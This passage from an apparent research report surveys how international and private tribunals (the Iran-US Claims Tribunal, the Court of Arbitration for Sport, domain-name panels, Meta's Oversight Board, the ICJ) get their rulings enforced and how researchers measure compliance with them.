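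Britain ended the dispute over prisoner voting by offering to let prisoners on temporary release vote, which affected very few people. The Council of Europe's governments accepted this as compliance in 2018, thirteen years after the judgment. Russia went much further in 2015, when it passed a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Strasbourg court therefore lost jurisdiction over future Russian conduct, although its rulings had not caused the expulsion.

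Migration then became the main complaint. In May 2025 Denmark and Italy published an open letter with Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The nine governments said the court's reading of the Convention made it too hard to expel foreigners who commit crimes and to respond when hostile states push migrants across a border. The Council of Europe's secretary-general, Alain Berset, answered that politicians should not use the court as a weapon. In December 2025, 27 of the 46 member states backed a statement with similar demands, and ministers agreed to prepare a political declaration on migration for their meeting in Chișinău in May 2026.

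The letter did not propose removing judges, cutting funds or leaving the Convention, so it is better described as criticism than as backlash. But signatures from more than half the member states put more pressure on judges than a complaint from one minister would. If the judges become more lenient towards governments on deportation, the court may keep its formal powers but use them less readily.

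### Bold rulings, allies and the power to appoint

Most of these conflicts followed a bold ruling, but the ruling's boldness does not explain how they ended. The West African judges kept all their powers after condemning torture by a sitting government, while the SADC judges lost their court after ruling on land. A bold ruling is more dangerous for a court when other governments fear the same judgment, as many did over land in Southern Africa and many do over deportation in Europe.

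Strong allies helped the West African court, but the WTO had far stronger ones. About 130 governments have asked to fill the Appellate Body's seats, and the United States alone has stopped them. The outcomes differed because The Gambia needed consensus to amend a treaty, while the same kind of rule let Mugabe and the United States veto appointments. Zimbabwe's economy was in ruins when Mugabe used his veto, which suggests that a determined government does not need great economic power if the rules let it leave a court without judges.

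No single government can leave the ICC or the Strasbourg court without judges by withholding its consent. The ICC's member states elect its judges by a two-thirds majority, and a parliamentary assembly elects the Strasbourg judges from lists that governments submit. Opponents have had to use slower or harder methods, such as sanctions, withdrawal or joint declarations. Shifts in power still matter, especially for a court that needs governments to make arrests, and six courts are too few to show how much each cause matters. But the two that stopped working both needed unanimous consent to appoint judges and had no rule keeping judges in office until replacements arrived.

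## Tribunals whose rulings are enforced by gatekeepers or escrow

The International Criminal Court can issue a warrant for a president, but it needs a government to arrest him. Some tribunals avoid this problem because someone other than the loser carries out their rulings, such as a bank that already holds the loser's money or a sports federation that controls whether the loser can compete. These tribunals come closer than any others in existence to ruling effectively on companies and hostile states, which would be likely defendants in disputes over frontier AI.

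### A billion dollars in a Dutch bank

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Algeria carried proposals between the two governments and recorded their agreement in the Algiers Declarations of 19 January 1981. Iran released the hostages, and the United States agreed to return Iranian money and end the lawsuits that American companies had brought against Iran in American courts over debts, contracts and seized property. The companies could instead take their claims to the new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three.

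The two governments consented to this, but the companies had no choice. Some had already persuaded American judges to freeze Iranian property, and they lost that protection. In its place they got a fund called the Security Account, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes. In August 1981 the United States transferred about $2 billion of Iranian money to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion in the account and sent the rest to Iran. When an American claimant won an award, the Algerian central bank, acting as escrow agent, told the Dutch bank to pay it, without needing Iran's approval. Iran had to make new deposits whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the Tribunal's president certified that all awards against Iran had been paid.

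Here the money was in place before anyone filed a claim, whereas a company that wins an investment case against a state may have to search the world for property that a national court will let it seize.

Private claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The Tribunal's *About* page reports about 1,000 claims of $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones, while the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* reports about 4,700 private American claims. Secretary of State John Kerry said in 2016 that the process had resolved all of them in its first twenty years and paid Americans more than $2.5 billion, according to Daily Sabah (2016). The Tribunal did not judge most of these claims, because the two governments settled the small ones for a lump sum in 1990. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, American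 officials then divided the money, making awards on 1,066 of 3,066 claims and paying the full principal and about 35% of the interest.

The Tribunal also had to keep the parties from misusing the account. In 1983 it refused to approve two settlements between American claimants and Iran, one for significantly more than the claimant had sought. An inflated settlement could have let the two sides share money meant to secure other people's claims.

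### Iran stops topping up the account

Iran topped up the account for years, partly with interest the account had earned. On 5 November 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to about $254 million, and Iran did not restore it to $500 million.

The United States complained to the Tribunal in 1993. Iran answered that the remaining private claims came to at most $62 million before interest, so the account held enough to cover them. It added that no other state had ever been required to give such a guarantee, and that the United States had given none for awards in Iran's favour. The Tribunal took until December 2000 to reject these arguments. It held that the agreement required $500 million in the account regardless of the value of the remaining claims, and that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. But it declined to order a deposit, because it expected Iran to comply.

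Iran still made no deposit, and the United States sued again. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges formally asked Iran to top up the account and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They also refused an American request to suspend Iran's claims until it complied.

This is an unusually clean comparison because the tribunal, the losing state and the treaty were the same throughout. American claimants kept getting their money from the account while Iran disregarded a ruling that only Iran could carry out. But Iran's refusal came when little was at stake. It had promised to add money if an award exceeded the balance, and it said it had met every award. Nobody knows what it would have done if the account had run out with billions in claims outstanding.

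No account secures Iran's claims against the United States, but the United States has paid some of them. In January 2016 it settled a claim over $400 million that Iran had put into a trust account for military equipment, returning the money with $1.3 billion in interest, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Secretary of State John Kerry defended the settlement as cheaper than losing the case, while critics called it a ransom because Iran released American prisoners at almost the same time. In 2020 the Tribunal awarded Iran about $29 million and ordered the United States to return several properties, including a Stradivarius violin, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. Iranian state media later said that the United States had deposited $43 million under that award, as reported in China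 Daily's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023). Iran had no obvious reason to exaggerate American compliance, so the report is probably right about the money. It is less clear whether Iran has received the properties.

Iran's largest claims, mostly over arms the Shah bought before the revolution, have been pending for more than forty years. The Tribunal held hearings on the biggest in 2019 and was still deliberating in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*. The lack of an escrow account for these claims is only one possible reason for the delay, since they are also bigger and more political than the private claims. In 2026 Iran reportedly filed a new case over US military strikes, relying on a 1981 US pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* expects the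 immediate effect to be more political than legal, since a similar case from 1996 is still pending.

### The right to compete

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, decides disputes among athletes, clubs and the federations that govern each sport. Athletes and clubs accept its jurisdiction when they join a federation, because the federation's rules send appeals there. They could refuse only by giving up organised competition.

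Sports federations enforce awards of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) by controlling competitions. If a football club ignores an award of unpaid wages to a player, FIFA, the world football federation, can stop the club from registering new players, deduct points or relegate it. The player does not need help from a court in the club's country. A doping ban is simpler to enforce, because organisers refuse the athlete entry.

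The *Statistiques / Statistics* of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) list two cases for 1986. CAS registered 1,005 in 2025, of which 779 were about football, according to Football Legal's *FIFA Publishes the CAS & Football Annual Report 2025* (2026). Although CAS is best known for doping cases, employment disputes were the largest group in 2024, with 322 of 917 cases, according to The Sports Examiner. As with the Andean Tribunal, some of these cases were brought because the parties had to use the tribunal. But parties appealed fewer than 1% of FIFA's 2025 decisions to CAS, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CAS appeals against FIFA decisions up 6%* (2026). Perhaps most losers accepted the result, or many could not afford to appeal.

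CAS is effective against athletes and clubs because the federations control competition, but this also makes it dependent on the federations. In February 2018 CAS overturned the doping sanctions on 28 Russian athletes for lack of evidence. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) still declined to invite those who wanted to take part in that month's Winter Games, and another CAS panel upheld its refusal. These organisations also have influence inside CAS. John Coates, president of ICAS, the council that runs CAS, was a vice-president of the IOC until 2024. The European Court of Human Rights found CAS sufficiently independent in 2018, but an athlete in a dispute with the IOC might reasonably doubt its independence.

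### European judges look behind the consent

For most of its history, CAS was subject to review only by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which can set aside an award on a few narrow grounds. Two European judgments in the summer of 2025 widened outside scrutiny of CAS.

Caster Semenya, a South African Olympic champion, has naturally high testosterone. The sport's governing body, World Athletics, required her to lower it with hormone treatment to compete in women's middle-distance races. She challenged the rule and lost at CAS in 2019 and in the Swiss court in 2020. On 10 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, its most senior panel, held that Switzerland had denied her a fair hearing. According to the court's press release, the Swiss judges had failed to examine her case with the particular rigour it required.

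The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *ECtHR Grand Chamber Ruling in Semenya v. Switzerland*, it held that Semenya's other complaints fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction because she is South African and World Athletics is based in Monaco. She received €80,000, six years and two Olympic Games after she became ineligible, which Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya’s Judicial Marathon* calls too late and too little.

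The second judgment came from a contract that RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club, signed in 2015. An investment company paid the club €300,000 for 30% of the economic rights in three players, meaning a share of any future transfer fees. FIFA, which bans such deals, fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from the transfer market for four registration periods. According to Mondaq's *The Res Judicata Effect Of Sports Arbitration Awards In The EU*, CAS shortened the transfer ban but otherwise upheld FIFA's decision, and the Swiss court dismissed the club's challenge. A Brussels appeal court then treated the CAS award as final, although no court in the European Union had checked whether FIFA's ban on such deals complied with EU law.

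On 1 August 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that national courts must be able to make that check when a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU. It observed that federations generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, who do not freely accept it, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. Compulsory arbitration can still be legitimate, for instance because it keeps the rules uniform, as long as judges in the EU can review the awards. In July 2026 the same court applied similar principles to federations' internal disciplinary bodies. Grelier and Pitesa's *The FIGC Judgment* explains that national judges must be able to suspend or annul an unlawful sanction.

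UEFA, the European football federation, has already adjusted its statutes. Since July 2026, they have allowed CAS to hear cases with Dublin as the legal seat, which puts the awards under the Irish High Court and therefore EU law, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Dublin Expected As The Venue For CAS Sports Arbitrations After UEFA Reform* (2026). The change gives athletes a better safeguard, but CAS may lose some of its uniformity, since a club in Belgium could now escape a sanction that still binds a club in Brazil.

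### Domain names

A .com address works only while a company called a registrar keeps it on file. Registrars need accreditation from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain-name system. ICANN requires them to include the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy in every customer's contract, so anyone who registers a name agrees in advance to answer complaints from trademark owners. The trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

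The first decision, in January 2000, went against a man who had registered the World Wrestling Federation's name as a domain name and offered to sell it to the company three days later for $1,000. A panel of one or three experts decides such cases on written arguments. It can only order the name cancelled or transferred to the trademark owner. The registrar waits ten business days and then makes the change, unless the loser has sued in a national court.

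The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency and the largest provider of these panels, received more than 6,000 complaints in each of 2023 and 2024. Trademark owners win more than 90% of decided cases, partly because many domain holders never reply. Trademark owners also choose which provider hears the complaint, which gives providers a commercial reason to please them. The legal scholar Michael Geist reported in 2001 that complainants won about 83% of cases before one panellist and about 60% before three. But domain holders with a strong defence are more likely to pay for a larger panel, so the difference does not prove bias.

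Domain name transfers happen almost automatically, but they do little to stop a determined cybersquatter, who can register another name for a few dollars. A gatekeeper has much more power over someone who has nowhere else to go. The International Skating Union tried to keep its athletes from going elsewhere by threatening to ban skaters who entered events it had not approved. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that the union's rules breached competition law. If rival events grow as a result, skaters will have less to fear from a ban.

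### A board that Meta pays for

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users accept Meta's terms when they join, but Meta is the one that agreed to obey the Board. Meta is both the defendant and the gatekeeper that enforces the ruling, and it normally has to carry out a decision on an individual post within seven days. The Board's wider policy recommendations are only advice.

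Meta has generally carried out the Board's binding decisions. By the Board's count at the end of 2025, the company had also adopted about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, at least in part. That is a high rate for advice, but the figure gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to a profitable product. In January 2025, without first consulting the Board, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the changes as hasty but had no power to reverse them.

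In 2026 the Board was still taking cases, including its first on a permanent account ban. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed 2026) judges that the Board has largely failed, citing fewer than 250 cases in five years and the fact that a ruling extends only to identical posts in a parallel context. This narrow reach matters more than the small number of cases. The Inter-American Court also decides few cases, but Colombian judges apply its reasoning to other cases. Meta's moderators have no similar duty to follow the Board's reasoning. User Rights, a private body that hears complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, reviews thousands of cases a year, but the Act does not require platforms to accept its decisions.

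Meta also funds the Board through a trust, which received $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust stops Meta from cutting off the money after a single unwelcome ruling, but Meta can decline to add more, just as Iran stopped topping up the Security Account.

### Coercion, contract or authority

Under the two-part test of recognition and meaningful action, whether any of this counts as authority depends on the audience. One could object that none of it does, because the Dutch bank was carrying out a contract and a club that pays wages to avoid a transfer ban is giving in to a threat.

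Banks, registrars and federations usually pass the test, because they treat rulings as binding and carry them out, much as national officials do for other international courts. Their reasons for doing so don't affect the result. Their compliance doesn't show that the losing party accepted the tribunal's authority, however. Iran did nothing when the Dutch bank paid an American company, and a cybersquatter does nothing when a registrar hands over a name. Iran's deposits before 1992 are better evidence that it accepted the Tribunal's authority, because Iran had to make them itself.

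The football club is a difficult case because it passes the test by acknowledging the award and paying, but Capps and Palmer Olsen would say that it was only responding to pressure. Their distinction is sound, but under it much of the compliance with national courts would not count as a sign of authority either. Many debtors pay a judgment only because a bailiff may come, and few people conclude that the court has no authority. Still, a club that pays only to keep registering players has no reason to pay once it leaves the league.

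A recent CAS ruling went against the gatekeeper that has to enforce it. In January 2026 the International Ice Hockey Federation decided to keep Russian teams out of the following season's competitions, citing safety and security. On 30 October the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2026) found the evidence insufficient and ordered the federation to admit the teams to five championships. The first is the World Junior Championship, which starts in Canada on 26 December. The Canadian government, which was not a party to the case, controls who enters the country.

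## Counting compliance with rulings

Researchers have measured how often governments obey a court, which case histories cannot show, by judging whether the loser complied with each of a tribunal's rulings and calculating a rate. Estimates for final judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) range from under 40% to 97%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how studies count compliance.

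### Final judgments of the ICJ

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, examined fourteen cases, leaving out interim orders and advisory opinions. He asked whether the loser had accepted the judgment as final and had performed its obligations reasonably and in good faith. He assumed compliance where he found little information and no public complaint. By these criteria, full compliance was about 60%, down from 80% for 1946 to 1987, according to Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*. With only fourteen cases, a single judgment moves the later rate by about seven percentage points.

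Constanze Schulte's book of the same year covered both judgments and interim orders from the late 1940s to 2002, according to the bookseller Wildy. She found only four final judgments that a state had openly and wilfully disregarded. Albania refused to compensate Britain for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel, Iceland kept British and German trawlers out of waters it claimed, Iran continued to hold American hostages, and the United States rejected a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Even in these cases, Schulte wrote, a later settlement or a change in the law or politics reduced the damage. Albania, for example, settled with Britain in the 1990s, more than forty years late. Open defiance is a much narrower category than incomplete performance, so the court's record looks better in her count than in Paulson's.

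Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, examined the likely failures, judgments after the Nicaragua case in which the winner had complained of non-compliance. He found "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance" with almost all of them. The ICJ judge Shigeru Oda had warned that states brought to court under compulsory jurisdiction would defy the result, but Llamzon concluded that the way the ICJ got its jurisdiction predicts compliance poorly. His sample can't quite settle the matter, because it would miss any states that went to court willingly and obeyed without giving anyone cause to complain. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, counted all the judgments on the merits since Nicaragua and also found no case of outright, lasting defiance. She partly credited outside political pressure and the parties' need for a definite end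 to their dispute.

The highest compliance figure comes from Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*. They listed 29 rulings by the ICJ and its interwar predecessor, the PCIJ, and counted a ruling as a success if both sides accepted and implemented its terms. Twenty-eight met that standard, three of them after one side had gone back to court. The exception was a 1997 judgment on a Danube dam project, which left Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate an arrangement they had still not reached. Democracy made little difference, as both governments complied in all nine disputes between two non-democracies.

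These studies often disagree about the same case. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* reviews the judgments that earlier studies rated as less than full compliance. Four concerned land or rivers, and Mitchell and Hensel count three of these as successes. Timing explains part of the disagreement. In 2006, after Paulson's study but before Mitchell and Hensel's, Nigeria and Cameroon agreed on how to carry out their judgment, and El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border.

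The other disputed success is harder to classify. In 1994 the ICJ awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert area that Chad and Libya had fought a war over. Libya withdrew its troops within months, but reports of a Libyan presence continued, and Paulson found a Libyan book from about 1999 whose seven maps all put the strip inside Libya. Coders also disagree about Iceland, which Schulte lists as defiant and Mitchell and Hensel list as compliant. Iceland's quarrel with Britain ended only after Britain accepted even wider Icelandic fishing limits, so a rule that treats the end of a claim as compliance can count a losing state as compliant even if it later got its way.

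Webb's own count is more recent and shows lower compliance. Of twenty final judgments over about a decade, she rates five as fully obeyed, four as partly obeyed and four as not obeyed. Another five imposed no obligation, which leaves two unaccounted for. Of the thirteen she graded, 38% were fully obeyed and 69% were at least partly obeyed.

Several of these grades are provisional. Uganda appears under full compliance because it had paid the Democratic Republic of the Congo the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million. The United States appears under non-compliance partly because, seven months after the judgment, nobody had reported talks about compensating Iran. Webb puts Japan under non-compliance because it began a new whaling programme after losing in 2014. Alter and colleagues, who look for recognition and meaningful steps, had treated the same case as a sign of authority.

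Tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have a better compliance record. Webb finds that states complied with fourteen of their fifteen final rulings, generally quite quickly. She suggests this is because the disputes are often technical and limited to one question, such as where a boundary runs or whether a government must release a ship, and because states can choose among several tribunals.

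### Why the Security Council does not enforce judgments

The UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment. Garay and colleagues think the veto is an important reason and see little prospect of change. The Council has been more useful when the loser was already prepared to obey. In 1994 it sent observers to the Aouzou Strip to confirm that Libyan troops had left.

Garay and colleagues want other states to enforce the ICJ's rulings. The ICJ already holds that each state owes some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, to every other party to a treaty or to all states. This allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority with no particular connection to The Gambia. Garay and colleagues argue that states also owe the duty to obey the ICJ to all other states, because international law forbids states to settle disputes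 by force and they therefore need a court that works.

If that is right, any government could answer defiance with countermeasures. These are steps, such as suspending a trade agreement, that the law normally forbids but allows in response to another state's breach. Governments could coordinate them through the General Assembly. They could also deny the defiant state some benefits of UN membership, vote against its candidates for the ICJ, or try to suspend or expel it from the UN.

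Under the ICJ's Statute, a decision binds only the parties, and lawyers disagree about whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures. But the greater difficulty is probably whether bystanders are willing to punish defiance. In Johns's model, they do so because they expect to need the court themselves, and a legal justification would not give them that motive. Such a justification would also help strong states punish weak ones more than the reverse.

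The veto would still block suspension and expulsion, which require a recommendation from the Security Council, but it does not apply to elections of ICJ judges. In November 2023 Russia's candidate lost, and the country had no judge on the court for the first time. Governments had many reasons to vote against Russia by then, and the defeat had no visible effect on its conduct.

### Interim orders

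Governments obey the ICJ's provisional measures (interim orders) much less reliably than its judgments. For decades it was unclear whether these orders were binding. In 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. Germany sued the United States, and the ICJ ordered it to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the court had decided the case. Arizona executed him anyway. In June 2001, the ICJ ruled in *LaGrand* that its interim orders are legally binding and that the United States had broken this one.

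Schulte, whose study ended soon afterwards, called the record on interim orders far from satisfactory. A 2023 count by the lawyer Matei Alexianu, which Garay and colleagues cite, put compliance at around 50% and falling. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives the same rough figure for the period since *LaGrand*. *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024), a Leiden University thesis, examines whether *LaGrand* made a difference, using a dataset on compliance that Vosloo assembled for May 1947 to the end of 2023. The dataset is public, so other researchers can check the coding.

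Comparing compliance before and after 2001 is difficult because states also changed what they asked for. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, split every request up to 2024 into its separate items. The number of items per case rose from 2.8 to 5.9, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of cases with a request also rose, from 33% to 42%, but this could be chance.

After its orders became binding, the ICJ granted at least one measure in 67% of the cases with a request, up from 39%, although Saengkrai and Yüksel had expected it to become more reluctant. It became stricter mainly in disputes that involved neither fighting nor a threat to anyone's life. A larger share of its orders therefore probably concerns wars and physical danger, which could lower the compliance rate even if governments were no more defiant than before. Saengkrai and Yüksel warn that their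 figures show only correlation, since lawyers were also becoming more practised at this kind of litigation.

*LaGrand* did change what a state risks by ignoring an order. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars, but Russia kept the Mejlis banned. In January 2024 the judges held that Ukraine had not proved the ban discriminatory, but that Russia had still broken the order by keeping it. They also found that the 2022 invasion violated the same order's requirement that both sides avoid aggravating the dispute. This was the first time any state had won a point against Russia at the ICJ, though Ukraine received only a formal finding and no money.

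The ICJ has also begun to monitor compliance with its orders more closely, and since 2020 it has been able to appoint three judges to do so. It often asks the losing state for reports, which it used to keep confidential. Under a rule in force since 2 February 2026, it must publish them as soon as possible, unless a party objects and the judges decide otherwise. That should help researchers, who have relied heavily on news reports and the winner's complaints. But a government that expects publication may write its report to impress the public, or refuse to send one. The rule also applies only when the judges ask for a report, and Gapsa (2022) notes that they did not ask Russia for any after ordering it to halt its invasion of Ukraine, perhaps because they expected it to disobey.

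Official reports may reveal little about conduct. After the ICJ ordered Myanmar in 2020 to prevent genocide, its government issued presidential directives to officials, but attacks on the Rohingya continued. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide in Gaza, and to let in basic services and humanitarian aid. At most two of the seventeen judges opposed any of the measures (Alexianu 2024, *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*). The court issued two more orders by the end of May. Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel did not comply, so near-unanimity among the judges was evidently not enough to secure compliance.

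### Investor awards and Strasbourg judgments

Under many treaties, a foreign company can take a government to arbitration over the treatment of its investment and win compensation. *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) checked whether governments paid these awards almost automatically, as lawyers often assumed. Its dataset, COPIID, covers 260 disputes up to the end of 2020 in which a state was in breach, with evidence on compliance up to the end of 2022. Sixteen coders searched for proof of payment, and others recoded a tenth of the cases as a check. The coders recorded a refusal only when they were nearly certain of it, and "unknown" when they found no evidence either way.

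| Outcome of awards of compensation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government paid in full or in part | 101 | 43% |
| Government clearly refused | 10 | 4% |
| A court or committee annulled the award | 17 | 7% |
| Unknown | 108 | 46% |

The payment rate for the 219 awards that were not annulled is 46% if governments paid none of the awards whose payment status is unknown, and 95% if they paid all of them. Paulson's rule of assuming compliance when nobody complains would push the figure towards the top of that range. The true rate is probably well inside the range, since 37 of the unknown awards were still in further proceedings or had been until recently.

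Such a dispute can also end without the state paying the award. In 2018 arbitrators ordered Egypt to pay the gas company Unión Fenosa about $2 billion. The company went to courts in five jurisdictions to enforce the award, while Egypt tried to have it annulled. In 2021 the two sides completed a settlement that restarted the company's gas plant and reorganised its ownership, with no direct payment from Egypt. If we counted only payments, we would classify this case as a failure, although both sides accepted the outcome.

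Strain and colleagues therefore also count disputes as resolved when the parties settled or an award was annulled. By that count, 61% of disputes are resolved, 31% are unresolved and 8% are still under appeal. They see an award as a focal point for bargaining, much as Ginsburg and McAdams see a judgment between states.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents every member government, keeps an official record of whether states comply with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Each judgment against a state stays open until the committee is satisfied with the response. The state may have to pay compensation, put right what happened to the applicant, and change the law or practice that caused the violation. Several thousand judgments are usually open at once, but that number is a poor measure of defiance because some judgments are recent and one unsolved problem,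 such as slow courts, can produce hundreds of them.

The Committee separates "leading" cases, which reveal a new problem, from repetitive ones. Leading cases that have stayed open for many years are a better sign of resistance. But a closed case shows only that the other governments were satisfied, as they were when Britain made a small change to its policy on prisoner voting.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

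A high compliance rate can mean that a court has great influence or that it hears only easy cases. Suppose that 100 disputes arise, and that losing governments obey 95% of rulings in the 80 low-stakes disputes and 30% in the 20 high-stakes ones. A court that hears only ten of the low-stakes disputes has a compliance rate of 95% and settles about 9.5 of them. A court that hears all 100 settles 76 low-stakes disputes and 6 high-stakes ones, so its compliance rate is only 82%, but it settles more than eight times as many disputes.

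Posner and Yoo's comparison of dependent and independent tribunals had this problem, and so does Mitchell and Hensel's 97% success rate for the ICJ. Mitchell and Hensel left out six disputes of the same kind in which the ICJ had no jurisdiction or could not decide, including one between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed that is still going on. If those six count as failures, the rate falls to 80%, which still leaves out every dispute that nobody took to court.

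For the same reason, a court's compliance rate can fall while its influence grows. If a court heard all 80 easy disputes and then took on the 20 hard ones, its rate would drop from 95% to 82%, but the number of rulings obeyed would rise from 76 to 82. Something like this may be happening at the ICJ, which had one or two cases at a time in the 1970s and now has twenty to thirty, including cases about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

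The calculation assumes, however, that defiance of one ruling does not encourage defiance of others. Garay and colleagues fear that states will lose faith in the ICJ if others ignore it without consequences. In the example, if hearing the hard cases lowered compliance in the easy ones from 95% to below 87.5%, the court would settle fewer disputes than by refusing the hard ones. None of the counts shows whether defiance has spread in this way.

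Another difficulty is that a government that does what a court orders might have done so anyway. Suppose that, without a court, 85% of the easy disputes and 5% of the hard ones would have ended the same way.

| | Disputes | Rulings obeyed | Same result without a court | Difference the court makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 80 | 76 | 68 | 8 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 69 | 13 |

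The court then accounts for only 13 of the 82 successes. On average, it settles an extra 0.25 disputes per hard case and 0.1 per easy case, so it has more effect per case where governments obey it less. The court that heard ten easy cases would have made a difference in only one. Every real count lacks the last two columns because nobody can observe what would have happened without the court.

A state recorded as complying with a ruling may have acted for other reasons. In 2011 the ICJ held that Greece had broken an agreement by objecting when its northern neighbour, then calling itself Macedonia, tried to join NATO. Webb counts Greece as complying in February 2019, when it became the first state to ratify the country's membership. But by then the country had agreed to become North Macedonia, giving Greece the name change it had demanded for years, so the judgment may have had little to do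 with the ratification.

Any compliance rate depends on when it is measured, because states may comply late or reverse themselves. Whether Italy complied with a 2012 ICJ ruling, for example, depends on the year and the part of the state examined. The ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to stop such claims, but in 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that victims could not be left without a remedy, and the claims resumed. Germany sued again in April 2022. The next day the Italian government set up a fund to compensate victims, and within a week Germany had dropped its request for an interim order.

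Vague rulings cause a similar problem. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with fishing and research in Nicaragua's waters. Colombia's representatives said the country had mostly won, because the judges had not told its navy to leave.

### When major powers refuse

The best-known refusal to comply came from the United States, which Nicaragua sued in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. When the ICJ decided that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid reparations.

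The Philippines brought a case against China under the Convention on the Law of the Sea after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground about 200 kilometres off the Philippine coast. China did not take part. In 2016 the arbitrators found that it had violated Philippine rights in the surrounding waters, and China's foreign ministry called the award null and void. Rodrigo Duterte, then the Philippine president, dismissed the award as a "piece of paper", though the current government relies on it. Webb notes that China has at times let Filipino fishers return, but this is weak evidence of compliance because China can withdraw access whenever it likes. In 2023 the Philippines cut a 300-metre floating barrier that China's coastguard was policing near the shoal.

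On 16 March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately. A Kremlin spokesman replied that the court needed both parties' consent and that Russia would not give it. But Russia had already accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention, on which Ukraine relied. Russia had ignored the order to suspend operations for nearly two years when the ICJ decided, in February 2024, that its jurisdiction under the convention did not cover Ukraine's central complaint about the use of force. *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that that order then lapsed, although the order not to aggravate the dispute probably did not.

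Major powers have also made concessions after refusing to take part in a case. Russia seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in 2013 and boycotted the arbitration the Netherlands brought over the seizure. In 2017 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement, under which Russia paid €2.7 million.

France boycotted the cases that Australia and New Zealand brought in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and it kept testing despite an interim order. The next year it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The ICJ then ended the cases because the applicants had got what they wanted. Because France never lost a final judgment, its change of conduct does not appear in a count of compliance with final judgments.

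India took part in an arbitration over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen, and lost in 2020. The arbitrators held that the marines had immunity. In June 2021 India's Supreme Court ended the prosecution and arranged for compensation to reach the families. The United States also complied with a ruling against its steel tariffs, though under threat of European retaliation.

Russia paid a small sum in these cases, and India dropped one prosecution. France could continue its weapons programme underground. None of them had to end a war or surrender territory it considered important. The cases are too few, and too obviously chosen for their outcomes, to support a compliance rate for major powers. But they fit a pattern in which major powers eventually comply when they have little to lose or have already changed their plans.

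Smaller powers have accepted much larger losses. In 2002 the ICJ awarded Cameroon the Bakassi Peninsula, where Nigeria had troops and police. Nigeria at first refused to hand it over, but after four years of mediation involving the UN Secretary-General, it agreed to leave and withdrew its forces.

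## Statistical studies of influence beyond the parties and of judicial caution

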